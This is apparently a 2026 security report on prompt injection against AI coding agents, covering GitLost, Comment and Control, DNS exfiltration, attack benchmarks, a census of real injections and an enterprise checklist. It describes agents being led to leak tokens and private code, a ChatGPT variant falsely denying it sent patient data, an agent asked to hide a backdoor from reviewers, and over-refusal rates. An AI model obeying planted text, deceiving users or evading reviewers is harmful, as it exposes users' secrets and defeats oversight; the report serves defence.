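Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", has a simple test for this kind of theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

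In GitLost, the private repository, the public issue and the public comment meet the three conditions. Levi applies the same test in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*. In Comment and Control, the private data were the credentials in the job's environment, and the outsider's text was a title, a comment or a hidden note. The data left through a comment, a log or a commit. The log is easy to overlook because people think of it as a record rather than a means of communication, but outsiders can often read it on a public project.

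The same combination had already allowed a leak on GitHub in 2025, when researchers used a public issue to make an agent with GitHub's MCP server reveal the names of a user's private repositories in a public pull request. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison observed that this one server supplied all three ingredients. A developer had asked that agent to look at the issues, whereas the agent in GitLost started without anyone asking.

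An agent that answers strangers' issues rarely needs the company's private code, so private data is usually the easiest part of the combination to remove. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that limits the agent to named repositories or to public ones. Limiting it to public repositories would have stopped GitLost however the attacker had worded the issue.

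Keeping out untrusted text is harder because the agent's job is to read it. GitHub's filter can hide content based on its author's standing in the project. It can restrict a code-review agent to changes that maintainers have already merged. For sorting issues, GitHub suggests a looser level that excludes newcomers but admits people who have contributed before. An attacker could get past that by first contributing something harmless. Maintainers can also approve an individual issue with a label or an emoji, but the issue may contain instructions they can't see, as in the Copilot attack.

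It is also difficult to stop an agent from sending data out. An agent that can only choose one of eight labels for each issue can still leak three bits per issue. That is far too slow to steal a codebase, but an attacker might extract a short password over many issues. Removing the agent's access to private data avoids the problem.

Willison distrusts products that claim to detect these attacks. He argues that a filter that catches 95% of them fails by the standards of web security, because attackers can keep trying. Noma, for example, tried different phrases to find one that worked.

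The test covers only theft by an attacker. The Cline compromise likely relied on an agent that read a stranger's text and could change files, even though its own job gave it access to little worth stealing. Leaks can also happen without an attacker, when an agent handles private data and puts it somewhere public. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published on GitHub through their coding agents. The developers had asked for screenshots to go with their changes for review, and the agents put them where anyone could see them. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some showed billing records.

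### When the way out is GitHub itself

A network filter usually allows or blocks traffic based on its destination. It can stop an agent from contacting an attacker's server, which would have blocked the simplest way of getting a token out. But an agent working on a GitHub project has to reach GitHub, so the filter must allow that traffic.

The attacker can then collect the data from GitHub like any other visitor. A filter that checks only addresses can't distinguish a commit containing stolen credentials from a bug fix, since both go to `github.com`. Even an allowlist with only `github.com` on it would therefore permit the leak.

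In Agentic Workflows, the filter is even less able to stop the leak. A separate job posts the comment after the agent has finished, so the leaked data doesn't pass through the agent's own network connection. A useful check would have to be based on which repository the data came from, which repository it is going to and who can read it there.

Since August 2025, GitHub's hosted MCP server has by default blocked tool calls that would put a recognised secret into a public repository (GitHub, 2025). This check helps against an agent that pastes a token into a comment, but it wouldn't have recognised a private README as a secret. Encoding also defeated a similar scanner in Guan's test.

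### Checking writes in a separate job

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published in March, starts from the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. It also predicts that a misled agent could hide credentials in issues, pull requests and comments. Agentic Workflows therefore separate the agent from both the credentials and the power to publish:

1. The agent runs in a container with read-only access to GitHub. A proxy outside the container holds the key for the AI service, and a gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers.
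2. When the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it submits a proposal. The system stores the proposal without acting on it.
3. After the agent stops, a second job examines the proposals. This job has no write access.
4. If they pass, further jobs carry them out, each with only the write permission it needs.

Ordinary software enforces some of the limits. A maintainer can allow comments but not pull requests, or at most three pull requests per run, and filters remove known secrets and unapproved web addresses. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that a model also looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code changes, and that the workflow stops if the model finds any.

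This design would have prevented most of Comment and Control. The agents' shells would have found no API key or GitHub token in another process, and Copilot could not have pushed its file directly. However, GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that the proxy doesn't authenticate code calling it from inside the agent's container, so an injected command could presumably still run up charges for the AI service.

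The check also depends on its settings. GitHub's documentation says that nothing goes out if the detection step fails. But in July, a workflow in GitHub's repository ran detection in a warning mode. The detector produced no result, and the workflow still created a pull request, with a notice that someone had to review it. This appears under GitHub's *feat* (2026), a proposed code change. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* also cautions that permitted outputs may be published automatically, and that the configuration determines whether anyone reviews them.

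### Why the check missed GitLost

The comment in GitLost was a permitted kind and contained no credentials or code. But it resulted from a prompt injection, which the detector is meant to catch. Detection is on by default, so unless Noma had turned it off, the detector let the comment through.

This is an easy mistake for the detector to make because it receives the workflow's instructions, the proposed output and any code changes, but doesn't look at the repositories themselves. A paragraph from a private README looks much like one from a public README. The detector is also a model, by default the same one that runs the agent, so a sufficiently well-crafted text may mislead both.

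Read-only access doesn't help either, because the harm came from permission to read. GitHub acknowledges in its documentation that checking outputs can't make up for a token with too much access.

A more dependable approach is to track where data comes from. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, describes labels that list the private repositories an agent may read. The agent may write only to a place whose own label includes everything on that list. In Noma's test, the rule would have worked like this:

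```
The agent may read:          {testlocal}
A public comment may hold:   {}
Result:                      no comment
```

The empty set doesn't include the private repository, `testlocal`, so the system would refuse the comment without examining its text, and no phrase in the issue could change the result. This rule also stops an agent with access to a private repository from posting anything in public, even if it's harmless.

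When GitHub Next described these labels, Agentic Workflows recorded them but didn't enforce them. The group acknowledged that its filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos", and Noma later demonstrated such a leak.

That seems to have changed. On 12 July, six days after Noma's report, GitHub merged a code change that lets maintainers opt out of protections against data flows from private to public repositories, which implies that the protections are now on by default. One restricts the agent to public repositories, and another takes into account whether the destination is public. The change doesn't mention GitLost, and GitHub may have begun the work before the report. If the protections work as described, they should prevent a repeat of Noma's attack.

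Some teams will have good reasons to opt out, such as publishing release notes that an agent writes from private code. Strict mode, the default, doesn't allow a blanket exemption but still allows exemptions for named MCP servers. A maintainer who exempts the GitHub server to get one workflow running may reopen the route that Noma used. It is safer to give that workflow a token for the one private repository it needs and to prevent it from reading strangers' issues.

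## Why tool access widens the attack surface: what the cases and tests show

The table below compares ten of the cases so far.

| Case | Who supplied the text | What acted on it | Credential in reach | Way out | Known harm | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex branch name | Whoever wrote the task request or named the branch | A shell, during setup | GitHub user access or installation token | The open network, or the agent's answer | None | Input checks, escaping, weaker tokens |
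| mcp-remote | A hostile server, or someone altering its traffic | PowerShell, when a login page should open | Logins saved on the developer's computer | The computer's own connection | None recorded at disclosure | Version 0.1.16 |
| `codexui-android` | Nobody; the package itself was malicious | The package | The Codex login file | A server posing as an error tracker | Stolen logins, number unknown | Removal from npm; owners must end stolen sessions |
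| Project settings in Codex CLI and Claude Code | The project's author | The harness, before the trust prompt | Saved logins; in one flaw, an Anthropic API key | The computer's own connection | None reported from these flaws | Waiting for the user's consent |
| Claude Code's GitHub Action | Anyone who opened an issue | Git, file-reading commands and WebFetch | `GITHUB_TOKEN`, Anthropic API key | Job summary, public download counts | None reported | An allowlist and three patches |
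| Gemini CLI's GitHub Action | The author of an issue or pull request | A shell, or the sandbox launcher | Gemini API key, GitHub token, Google Cloud sign-in | A public issue, or the attacker's server | None beyond the researchers' test | No automatic trust; enforced allowlists |
| Cline | Probably the author of an issue | Probably Claude's shell, then a release job | Publishing tokens | Probably the network | An unauthorised release with about 4,000 downloads | No cache in release jobs; trusted publishing |
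| OpenAI's Codex repository | The author of an issue | Codex's shell | The runner's tokens | A debugging channel and the shared cache | None | A model without tools |
| GitLost | The author of an issue | The agent's reading and commenting tools | A token for private repositories, which the agent used but didn't reveal | A public comment | None | Limits on data from private repositories |
| Comment and Control | The author of a title, issue or comment | An ordinary program that lists processes | API keys and GitHub tokens | A comment, log or commit | None reported | Partial: one blocked program and new advice |

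In nine of the ten cases, the attacker only had to supply text or files that the agent would handle in its normal work. The exception is `codexui-android`, whose users installed the thief's program themselves. In most cases, the attacker could also reach a credential that the task didn't require. Sorting Cline's issues, for instance, didn't require the credentials for publishing Cline.

The cases differ most in what the model did. It played no part in the Codex branch flaw, the mcp-remote flaw or most of the project-settings flaws. Tool access still mattered in those cases because the harness had to run Git, open login pages and start MCP servers for the model, and each of those steps handled outside text. In most of the CI cases, including GitLost and Comment and Control, attackers had to get a model to follow their instructions.

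Only two cases are known to have harmed anyone outside a research team. The decisive step in each was simple. One thief had an npm token that still worked, and the other copied a file.

### Counting the paths

A small count shows why each new tool adds more risk than it seems to. Suppose an agent has:

- four sources of outside text: issues, project files, web pages and MCP servers
- three tools that act: a shell, a file editor and a browser
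- two ways out: a web request and a public comment

An attack that steals data needs an input the agent reads, a tool it can use and a way to send the data out. With four inputs, three tools and two ways out, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible paths. Adding one more of each, such as error reports, a database tool and a public job log, raises the total to 5 × 4 × 3 = 60. If the team instead removes both ways out, no paths remain, regardless of what the agent reads or which tools it has.

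Changing the shortest list has the largest effect on the number of paths. Adding one more source of text raises the number from 24 to 30, while adding a third way out raises it from 24 to 36. Closing one of the two original ways out reduces it to 12.

The count doesn't measure likelihood or severity. A public issue that any stranger can write is much more likely to be the entry point than an MCP server that the company runs, and a path to a publishing token is worse than a path to a test password. Some combinations won't work at all. Other combinations cross from one job to another, as in the Cline case, and a count for a single agent doesn't include them.

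The zero also applies only to theft. An agent with no way to send data out can still delete files or add a back door to the code it is writing. Because the figure counts only theft paths through one agent, it is useful for comparing two designs but not for estimating risk.

### A way out that was missing from the list

The zero is correct only if the team has found every way data can leave. ChatGPT can run Python code in a container that OpenAI had closed to the internet. Ordinary connections from it failed, but programs could still use DNS, the system that turns a name such as `example.com` into a numerical address. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how DNS let data out.

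A program that looks up `hello.example.com` sends the name to a resolver, a server that finds addresses for other programs. The resolver passes the query along until it reaches the server responsible for `example.com`. That server's owner can then read the word "hello", even though the program never connected to the server. The answer returns by the same route and can also carry data. Check Point's researchers used this two-way channel to extract data from conversations and control the container remotely.

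The attack began when a victim pasted a malicious prompt into a chat or opened a custom version of ChatGPT whose author had built in such instructions. In one demonstration, a user gave a custom "personal doctor" version a PDF of laboratory results. It sent the patient's name and its assessment to the researchers' server without asking for approval. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it hadn't.

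OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished the fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News reports no evidence of malicious use. Check Point demonstrated the leak in ChatGPT's Python environment rather than in Codex, and it exposed conversations rather than GitHub tokens. The leak is still a good reason to distrust the word "offline" in a product's documentation. OpenAI had blocked the usual connections, but the container also needed a service that few people think of as a connection. Hugging Face's download counts and the debugging channel in GitHub's runner were similar oversights.

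### The 2025 tests

Disclosed cases show what can go wrong, but not how often a model follows planted text. Researchers measure that by running many attacks under the same conditions. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents AIShellJack, a test with 314 planted instructions. They cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do once they have access to a computer.

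The researchers put each instruction in a file of coding rules, which developers often download to tell an agent how to write code. They asked the agent to rework a project according to those rules. They tested the editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both set to run commands without asking. An attack succeeded if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's aim.

With Cursor choosing the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of attacks succeeded, depending on the project. Instructions aimed at credentials worked 68.2% of the time on average. On one of the five projects, the researchers also ran the same two models in both editors:

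| Model | Attacks that succeeded in Cursor | Attacks that succeeded in GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Gemini was the weaker model in Cursor but the stronger one in Copilot. A success rate therefore applies only to a model in a particular harness, so a company can't judge an agent by its model alone.

The test conditions favoured the attacker, because the developer had turned off approvals and, in the main tests, told the agent to follow the file that contained the attack. A command counted as a success even if it achieved nothing, but Liu and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 89.6% of the successes had fully carried out the attacker's aim. The wording of the planted text made a big difference. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, at least 15 worked whatever the developer asked for, but some plainer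 versions of the planted text worked once or not at all.

*Takedown* found vulnerabilities that didn't depend on such permissive settings. Lee and colleagues ran arbitrary commands in five of the eight agents they studied, and all five were vulnerable with their default settings. All eight put a project's rule files into the prompt, and seven did so without telling the user. But the study looked for at least one working attack on each agent, so it gives no success rate.

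The AIShellJack tests date from May 2025, and the vendors have since replaced the models and much of the software around them.

### How newer models and harnesses score

Success rates for a single attempt are mostly much lower in the 2026 tests. *AutoRedClaw* (October 2026) includes 30 cases with instructions planted in emails, files and web pages. Codex with GPT-5.4 followed the planted instructions in seven cases (23.3%), and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in five (16.7%), too small a difference to rank the two. Claude Code scored far worse on the user's own tasks, at 36.7% compared with 70.0% for Codex.

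*CredLeakBench* (2026) found a similar tradeoff when it tested whether models would give credentials to someone who shouldn't have them. When the user had explicitly asked the agent to log in, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 31.2% of runs. Without such a request, it leaked them in 1.8%, but its rate of wrongful refusals rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. A low leak rate means little if the agent also refuses legitimate tasks, so safety tests should report both leaks and wrongful refusals.

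A public competition produced the lowest attack success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that entrants succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 chats with Claude Opus 4.5 and in 8.5% of about 19,600 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate across models in coding scenarios was 2.51%, which the paper suggests may be low because these scenarios used real transcripts from coding agents, which resemble the data in models' safety training.

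But 0.5% of 12,000 is about 60 successful attacks. Entrants got Opus 4.5 to perform 13 of the 37 forbidden actions at least once, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to perform all 37. An attacker who can keep opening issues cares more about these totals than about the success rate of a single attempt.

Anthropic's published figures from tests of Opus 4.5 in coding environments show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites these figures. The last column gives the expected success rate after *n* attempts if each had the same independent chance of success, calculated as 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ.

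| Attempts | Anthropic's success rate | Rate if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

Within ten attempts, attackers succeeded almost as often as they would if each attempt had an independent chance of success, but within a hundred they succeeded much less often than that. Some targets are probably easy to compromise, while others resist nearly every attack. For a defender facing a very persistent attacker, this is better than the 4.7% single-attempt success rate alone would suggest, but a defence that fails 63% of the time within a hundred attempts can't be the only thing protecting a publishing token.

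Attackers can also revise an injection that fails and try again. *IterInject* (2026) tested nine goals against Claude Code. Planting the instruction directly achieved one goal, while repeatedly refining the text achieved five. The attacks achieved all three goals that involved leaking information, including revealing environment variables, but fully achieved none of the three that involved lasting changes to files.

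Models now seem fairly good at recognising blatant theft. In *Bad Memory* (2026), GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, identified a planted instruction to send away an SSH key. They usually deleted it, and GPT-5.2 wrote a rule against such instructions. But another malicious instruction only specified which version of a package to use when running tests, and GPT-5.2 copied it into `AGENTS.md`, where later runs would read it.

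*Beyond the Payload* (2026) planted attacks in repositories and varied what the developer asked for. In every combination of agent and model, attacks succeeded most often and users got the fewest warnings when the developer asked the agent to run the tests, probably because running tests normally involves executing whatever commands the project specifies. Codex with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 was the most vulnerable combination, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant.

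The newer agents do better, but nobody can calculate by how much, because the 2025 and 2026 tests used different attacks, permissions and definitions of success. Those differences explain part of the drop from 84% to 23%. The 2026 tests are also becoming outdated, because OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.5 came out in April.

### Attempts in the wild

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026), Nakibly and Babo published the first large count of real prompt injection attempts on GitHub. They searched about 142.7 million public issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that agents still receive. Checks by two AI models and a manual review left 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 19 were attempts to steal secrets.

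Some of the attackers had studied their targets. More than half of the attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually one that sorted issues, and nine used the real names of its tools or output fields. In July 2026, someone opened an issue in Gemini CLI's repository that looked like an ordinary bug report. It contained hidden instructions for Google's agent for finding duplicate issues to copy its GitHub token, in disguised form, to a place where a later step might publish it. Another hidden text, in OpenAI's Codex repository, was written to look like an update to the instructions of the agent that labels issues.

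Nakibly and Babo then replayed all 43 attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and the other four resisted. When the researchers removed the hidden comments before the model read the issue, no attack succeeded.

The census excludes instructions in plain view, such as the issue title that Khan used in his test of Cline's agent. It also counts attempts without establishing whether any of them worked on the real agents.

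Attackers also still target automation that has no AI in it. The security company Radware, where Nakibly works, found 83 issues, pull requests and comments with hidden commands aimed at CI jobs in 61 repositories, according to a November post by rulestack on the developer site DEV Community. Such commands exploit workflows that paste an issue's text into a shell script, the same mistake that allowed the branch-name attacks. The census had set aside 30 payloads of this kind because they weren't meant for an agent. Its count of 43 and Radware's 83 don't compare well because the two searches had different aims.

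Two incidents from early 2026 show how attackers mix old and new methods. According to Datadog, the hackerbot-claw account opened 16 pull requests and two issues and wrote eight comments across nine repositories in six organisations between 27 February and 2 March. It mostly targeted ordinary workflow mistakes. After the break-in at Trivy, someone published a release on Open VSX with instructions for AI agents already on users' computers. Robert writes on a personal blog that the instructions were to write a report and upload it to GitHub, and that the release was exposed for about 34 hours. No public repository with the intended name has turned up, so the plan may have failed.

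These numbers are small compared with those for ordinary credential theft. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reported in November that a program that steals secrets from GitHub's CI jobs ran in more than 1,800 repositories. The program spread through stolen tokens, and an attacker who already has a working token doesn't need to manipulate a model.

### Why disclosed flaws don't give a rate of attack

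The long list of flaws doesn't show that agents are under constant attack, nor does the short list of victims show that they are safe. The number of disclosures depends on how many researchers are looking, which products they choose and which vendors pay for reports. Several researchers may also report the same flaw, as happened with the Git settings.

Nobody can calculate the rate of attack, because nobody knows how many attempts are made or how many agents are exposed to them. A company whose token is stolen may never learn how the thief got it. Published attacks are almost all researchers' successes, because attackers don't publish theirs.

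The figure of one in 3.3 million has a proper denominator, but it doesn't measure the risk to a given project, because most GitHub issues never reach a privileged agent and attackers choose their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were in repositories belonging to six organisations: Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic. Another 11 came from a single account, which planted the same bait in its own repositories to make visiting agents star and follow its projects.

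Automated counts of attacks deserve particular suspicion. Of the items that reached manual review in the census, the second AI model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 were. The rest were mostly false alarms or instructions meant for a project's own agents. A security product that reports thousands of blocked prompt injections may be counting similar items.

### Old faults or a lasting risk

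Some security specialists see all this as old software flaws in a new product, which ordinary engineering will fix, and they have plenty of evidence. The flaws involving the Codex branch name and the mcp-remote login address were plain command injection. According to the Openwall notice about the February attacks, an existing security baseline for open-source projects already covers the weaknesses involved. BeyondTrust, quoted in The Hacker News, wants agents' containers to get "the same rigor as any other application security boundary". Even the hidden instructions in the census stopped working after a simple program removed the comments.

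The opposing view is that no patch fully removes the risk from an agent that must read outside text and act on it. This is plausible because, as Microsoft describes, GitHub's workflows used to carry out fixed steps, and now a model reads natural language and decides what to do next. The outside text is often a request that the agent is supposed to act on.

One attack in the census shows how hard that is to patch. The owner of a small game bot on the chat service Discord uses a coding agent to build features that users request. One user asked for a new command that would also secretly award them a million points, and told the agent to hide this part from reviewers. The request was in plain English and came through the proper channel, so there was no malformed input for a filter to catch. Whether it was an attack depended on what the owner would have wanted. In a related 2026 demonstration,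 Mozilla's 0DIN team showed that even a clean-looking repository can expose Claude Code to prompt injection, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026).

I expect ordinary engineering to deal with most of the cases in the table. A patch can permanently fix flaws where the harness ran the command, though GuardFall suggests that many vendors will first try weaker filters. If the model followed planted text, patching the model only makes an attack less likely to succeed, as Anthropic's figures for repeated attempts show. Ordinary engineering can still help in these cases by having the harness limit what a misled agent can reach, as OpenAI did when it gave the job of labelling issues to a model with no tools.

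The remaining disagreement is about agents that need the whole combination. An agent fixing a bug that a stranger reported, for example, has to read the report, change the code and run it. Keeping secrets away from that agent prevents theft but not a back door like the one in the Discord request, so the person who reviews the change is the last defence against it. For these agents the second view is right, at least until someone builds a model that withstands unlimited attempts.

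Teams also keep creating new text for agents to trust. Two thirds of the hidden text addressed to AI that Nakibly and Babo found in issues, pull requests and comments came from projects whose own agents leave each other notes there. This use grew fivefold in four months. In ten projects, 47 of the notes recorded approvals or skipped checks, and anyone who can comment could imitate one. A simple fix is for the harness to check who wrote a note before acting on it, but each project first has to notice that it needs this check.

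## What an enterprise deployment should check

A company usually can't repair a flaw in a vendor's agent, but it can limit the agent's access before anyone finds the flaw. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which gives general advice from six security agencies in five countries, including CISA. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and widening an agent's access in stages. Changing a company's main product is hardly a low-risk task, so many companies probably don't follow the first recommendation. They can still follow the second by starting with repositories where a bad change is easy to spot and undo.

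The checks below start with credentials because a token with narrow permissions limits the damage even from undiscovered flaws. A company that runs agents on public repositories should do check 9 first, since anyone with a GitHub account can start an attack there.

| | Check | Case it would have stopped or limited | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List every agent and its GitHub access | GitLost, if someone had questioned the extra token | Staff time; developers lose unlisted tools |
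| 2 | Narrow each token and shorten its life | Codex branch name: a smaller theft | More requests for access |
| 3 | Keep tokens out of the container | Codex branch name; Comment and Control | A proxy to run and maintain |
| 4 | Test the setup stage separately | Codex branch name, if OpenAI had done it | Slower or more limited setup |
| 5 | Limit outbound connections | Gemini CLI's Google Cloud sign-in | Failed downloads until someone extends the list |
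| 6 | Separate the agent's commands from other programs and logins | Gemini CLI's API key | Some build tools fail in a sandbox |
| 7 | Control project settings that start programs | Codex CLI and Claude Code project settings | Central approval for shared tools |
| 8 | Enforce minimum versions and central policy | Flaws that vendors have already fixed | Agents may refuse to start during an outage |
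| 9 | Split up CI jobs that read outsiders' text | Cline; OpenAI's Codex repository | Slower releases, more workflow files |
| 10 | Keep logs and rehearse revocation | Cline's unauthorised release | Storage, privacy and staff time |

### Find every agent and its access

An organisation's GitHub settings list the apps that people have installed and the repositories each app can access. That list doesn't include agents in workflow files, on laptops or on personal subscriptions. GitHub warns that most of its Copilot policies affect only people who get their licence from the company. An administrator has to turn on a separate policy to block Copilot's cloud agent from all the company's repositories, including for people on personal plans. A company that wants the agent can limit it to selected repositories, but GitHub then lets any Copilot agent user with write permission to those repositories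 assign it work.

A record for each agent might look like this:

```
Agent:            issue sorter
Owner:            web team
Runs in:          CI job, started by any new issue
Reads:            strangers' text
Repositories:     website
Token:            GITHUB_TOKEN (read code, write issues)
Lasts:            until the job ends
Readable inside:  yes
To revoke:        cancel the job, disable the workflow
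```

"Readable inside" records whether an injected command could copy the token. A good answer is "no", or "yes" if the token can do very little.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend refusing any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and regularly comparing the registry with what is running. An enterprise can test the registry by picking five apps or tokens from its live systems and looking them up. Starting from the registry would only confirm that the listed agents exist. The agencies also want each agent to have its own identity. If several agents share one token, an investigator can't easily tell which one acted, and revoking the token stops them all.

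### Measure a token's reach in repository-hours

A token's exposure can be roughly measured as the number of repositories it can access multiplied by the hours it remains valid. A token valid for eight hours on 400 repositories has 3,200 repository-hours of exposure, compared with one repository-hour for a token valid for one hour on a single repository.

| | Valid for 8 hours | Valid for 1 hour |
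|---|---|---|
| 400 repositories | 3,200 | 400 |
| 1 repository | 8 | 1 |

This measures reach, not the probability of loss, which depends on whether an outsider can get text or commands to the agent and whether those commands can read the token and send it out. A 3,200-hour token that only a well-isolated service handles may be safer than a one-hour token in a job that strangers can start.

The measure also counts every repository and every hour equally. A script can copy a lot of code in its first few minutes, so cutting a token's life from eight hours to one may prevent little of the theft, whereas limiting the token to one repository protects the other 399 however fast the thief works. But if the repository still exposed publishes a package that thousands of people install, it may matter more than the rest, so it's worth counting write access separately.

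The figure can be far too low if the thief can renew the access token. GitHub's refresh tokens last six months by default, or roughly 4,400 hours. A thief with a usable refresh token could keep access to the 400 repositories for that long, which is about 1.76 million repository-hours.

The best token covers only the repositories and permissions that the task needs. OWASP recommends using short-lived credentials for a single task instead of a developer's own, and the government guidance recommends that they expire when the job ends. A team can test a token's scope by creating an empty private repository that the task doesn't need and asking the agent to list its branches, which GitHub should refuse to do.

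### Put the token behind a proxy

A credential proxy, such as the one in Anthropic's cloud, keeps the token outside the sandbox and adds it to approved requests. An injected command can still send requests through the proxy while it runs. If the proxy allows reads from 400 repositories, the command can read all 400. The proxy's rules therefore matter as much as its location. In Anthropic's cloud, for example, GitHub API requests can reach only the repositories attached to the session, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*.

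Requests to GitHub are normally encrypted from end to end, so a simple proxy can't add a token to them. Anthropic describes two solutions. The agent can use a tool, such as an MCP server for Git, that passes each operation to a service outside the sandbox. Or the proxy can decrypt each request, add the token and encrypt it again, which requires the container to trust the proxy's certificate. The second approach works with more programs, but someone has to manage the certificates. Some programs also ignore proxy settings, so the network should block direct connections.

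A developer can undo this protection by accident. If someone sets `GH_TOKEN` in the settings of an Anthropic cloud environment, the token enters the container unchanged, and everyone who uses that environment can read it. Anthropic suggests checking with `echo $GH_TOKEN`, which prints the placeholder `proxy-injected` if the proxy is in use. If it isn't, the command can print the real token into the conversation. This version doesn't:

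```
test "$GH_TOKEN" = proxy-injected && echo "proxy" || echo "not proxy"
```

The agent has to run the line itself, and `GITHUB_TOKEN` needs the same test.

Some credentials have to stay inside the container, and it is sensible to limit each one to the task it is there for. On OpenAI's service for companies that build their own agents, the one key that stays inside can connect the container and do nothing else, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*.

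Codex cloud is a separate product. Its customers can check whether the address Git saved for a repository contains a credential, which is where BeyondTrust found the GitHub token:

```
git remote get-url origin | grep -c '@'
```

If an address begins with `https`, 1 means it probably contains a credential and 0 means it doesn't. Even if the result is 0, the container may still hold a token in a variable or another Git setting.

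### Run the same test in setup and in the agent stage

An agent may look well contained if a team tests it only after setup has finished. Put these harmless commands in the setup script, then ask the agent to run them again in Bash:

```
curl -sI https://example.com | head -n 1
getent hosts example.com
compgen -e
```

The first prints a status of 200 if an ordinary outbound web request succeeds. The second prints an address if name lookups work, which matters because the ChatGPT leak used them. The third lists the names of the environment variables without their values.

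In Codex cloud, the web request should succeed during setup and fail in the agent stage, unless the customer has turned on internet access. Customers can restrict only the agent's network, so the best defence during setup is to give the setup scripts few secrets, such as a read-only password for one package store. Anthropic's setup scripts are subject to the environment's network access level, but they run with administrator rights in the session's virtual machine. Anthropic reuses the resulting files for about seven days, so a harmful file could reach later sessions.

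Copilot's cloud agent needs a separate setup test too, because GitHub applies its firewall only to processes that the agent starts.

### Read the allowlist as an attacker would

Default allowlists exist so that builds work, and they can be very broad. The default in Anthropic's cloud includes every address under `amazonaws.com` and `googleapis.com`, where anyone can rent storage. Codex's preset for common dependencies includes `github.com`. A good list includes only the addresses the project needs, and the company knows who can publish at each one.

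Codex can also restrict the agent to requests that fetch data, which blocks ordinary uploads. However, a fetch request can still leak a secret in its URL. The attack that used Hugging Face's download counts required only fetch requests.

Organisation administrators don't always control these allowlists. *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (GitHub, 2026) describes settings that let them apply one policy to all repositories and stop repository administrators from adding exceptions. By default, though, each repository's administrators still set its policy. Anthropic has no organisation-wide allowlist for its cloud environments. Administrators can offer a shared environment, but members keep their own environments as well.

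Rules about commands are a poor substitute for network rules. Anthropic notes that a rule against `curl`, a common download program, doesn't match `/usr/bin/curl`, which is the same program called by its full path. On developers' machines, Codex runs commands without network access by default. But OpenAI warns that once a developer turns network access on, it is unrestricted unless a separate proxy feature is also on.

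A strict allowlist will break some builds at first. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Before allowing the address, a maintainer should find out why the agent made the request, because planted text may have prompted it.

### Check the sandbox on developers' machines

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic. It covers only shell commands, so a company that also wants to isolate the file tools, MCP servers and hooks has to run Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine.

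Two further settings control whether commands can run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it, but `failIfUnavailable` makes the program exit instead. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to retry it outside, and setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents this. An administrator who sets `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` centrally also stops a repository's own settings from loosening the sandbox.

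To test the sandbox, ask Claude to create an empty file in the home folder:

```
touch ~/sandbox-probe
```

The command should fail unless the company has allowed writing there. The developer shouldn't type it at Claude Code's own command prompt, because commands entered there usually run outside the sandbox. Codex has a command for this test. On Linux, it is `codex sandbox linux` followed by the command to try.

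Read access needs a separate test because a sandbox that blocks writing may still let a command read a login file. An administrator can test this by putting a file containing only the word "dummy" next to the real credentials, blocking reads of both, and asking the agent to open the dummy with its file tool and then from the shell. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, the read blocks that administrators set for Codex on native Windows cover its direct file tools but not programs started from the shell.

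In CI jobs, the same test should search the agent's parent process for dummy secrets, since Gemini CLI's API key was readable there.

### Make sure central policy really applies

Central policy can stop a project from choosing which programs start. In Codex, administrators can allow only the company's own hooks and list the permitted MCP servers. For a local server, Codex compares the server's name and command with the list. An entry that permits a general program such as `python3` may therefore let a project choose which script that program runs. Listing a dedicated program that the company installs itself is safer.

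Administrators can check whether a project can still start programs by creating a test project whose MCP settings start a script that only creates a marker file. They then open and trust the project in a disposable environment. If the marker file appears, the project was able to start the script.

Policies can fail to apply for several reasons:

- The setting is only a default. Codex has "requirements", which users can't override, and "managed defaults", which they can change during a session.
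- The agent never received the policy. On a first launch, Codex and Claude Code normally carry on without the central policy if they can't download it.
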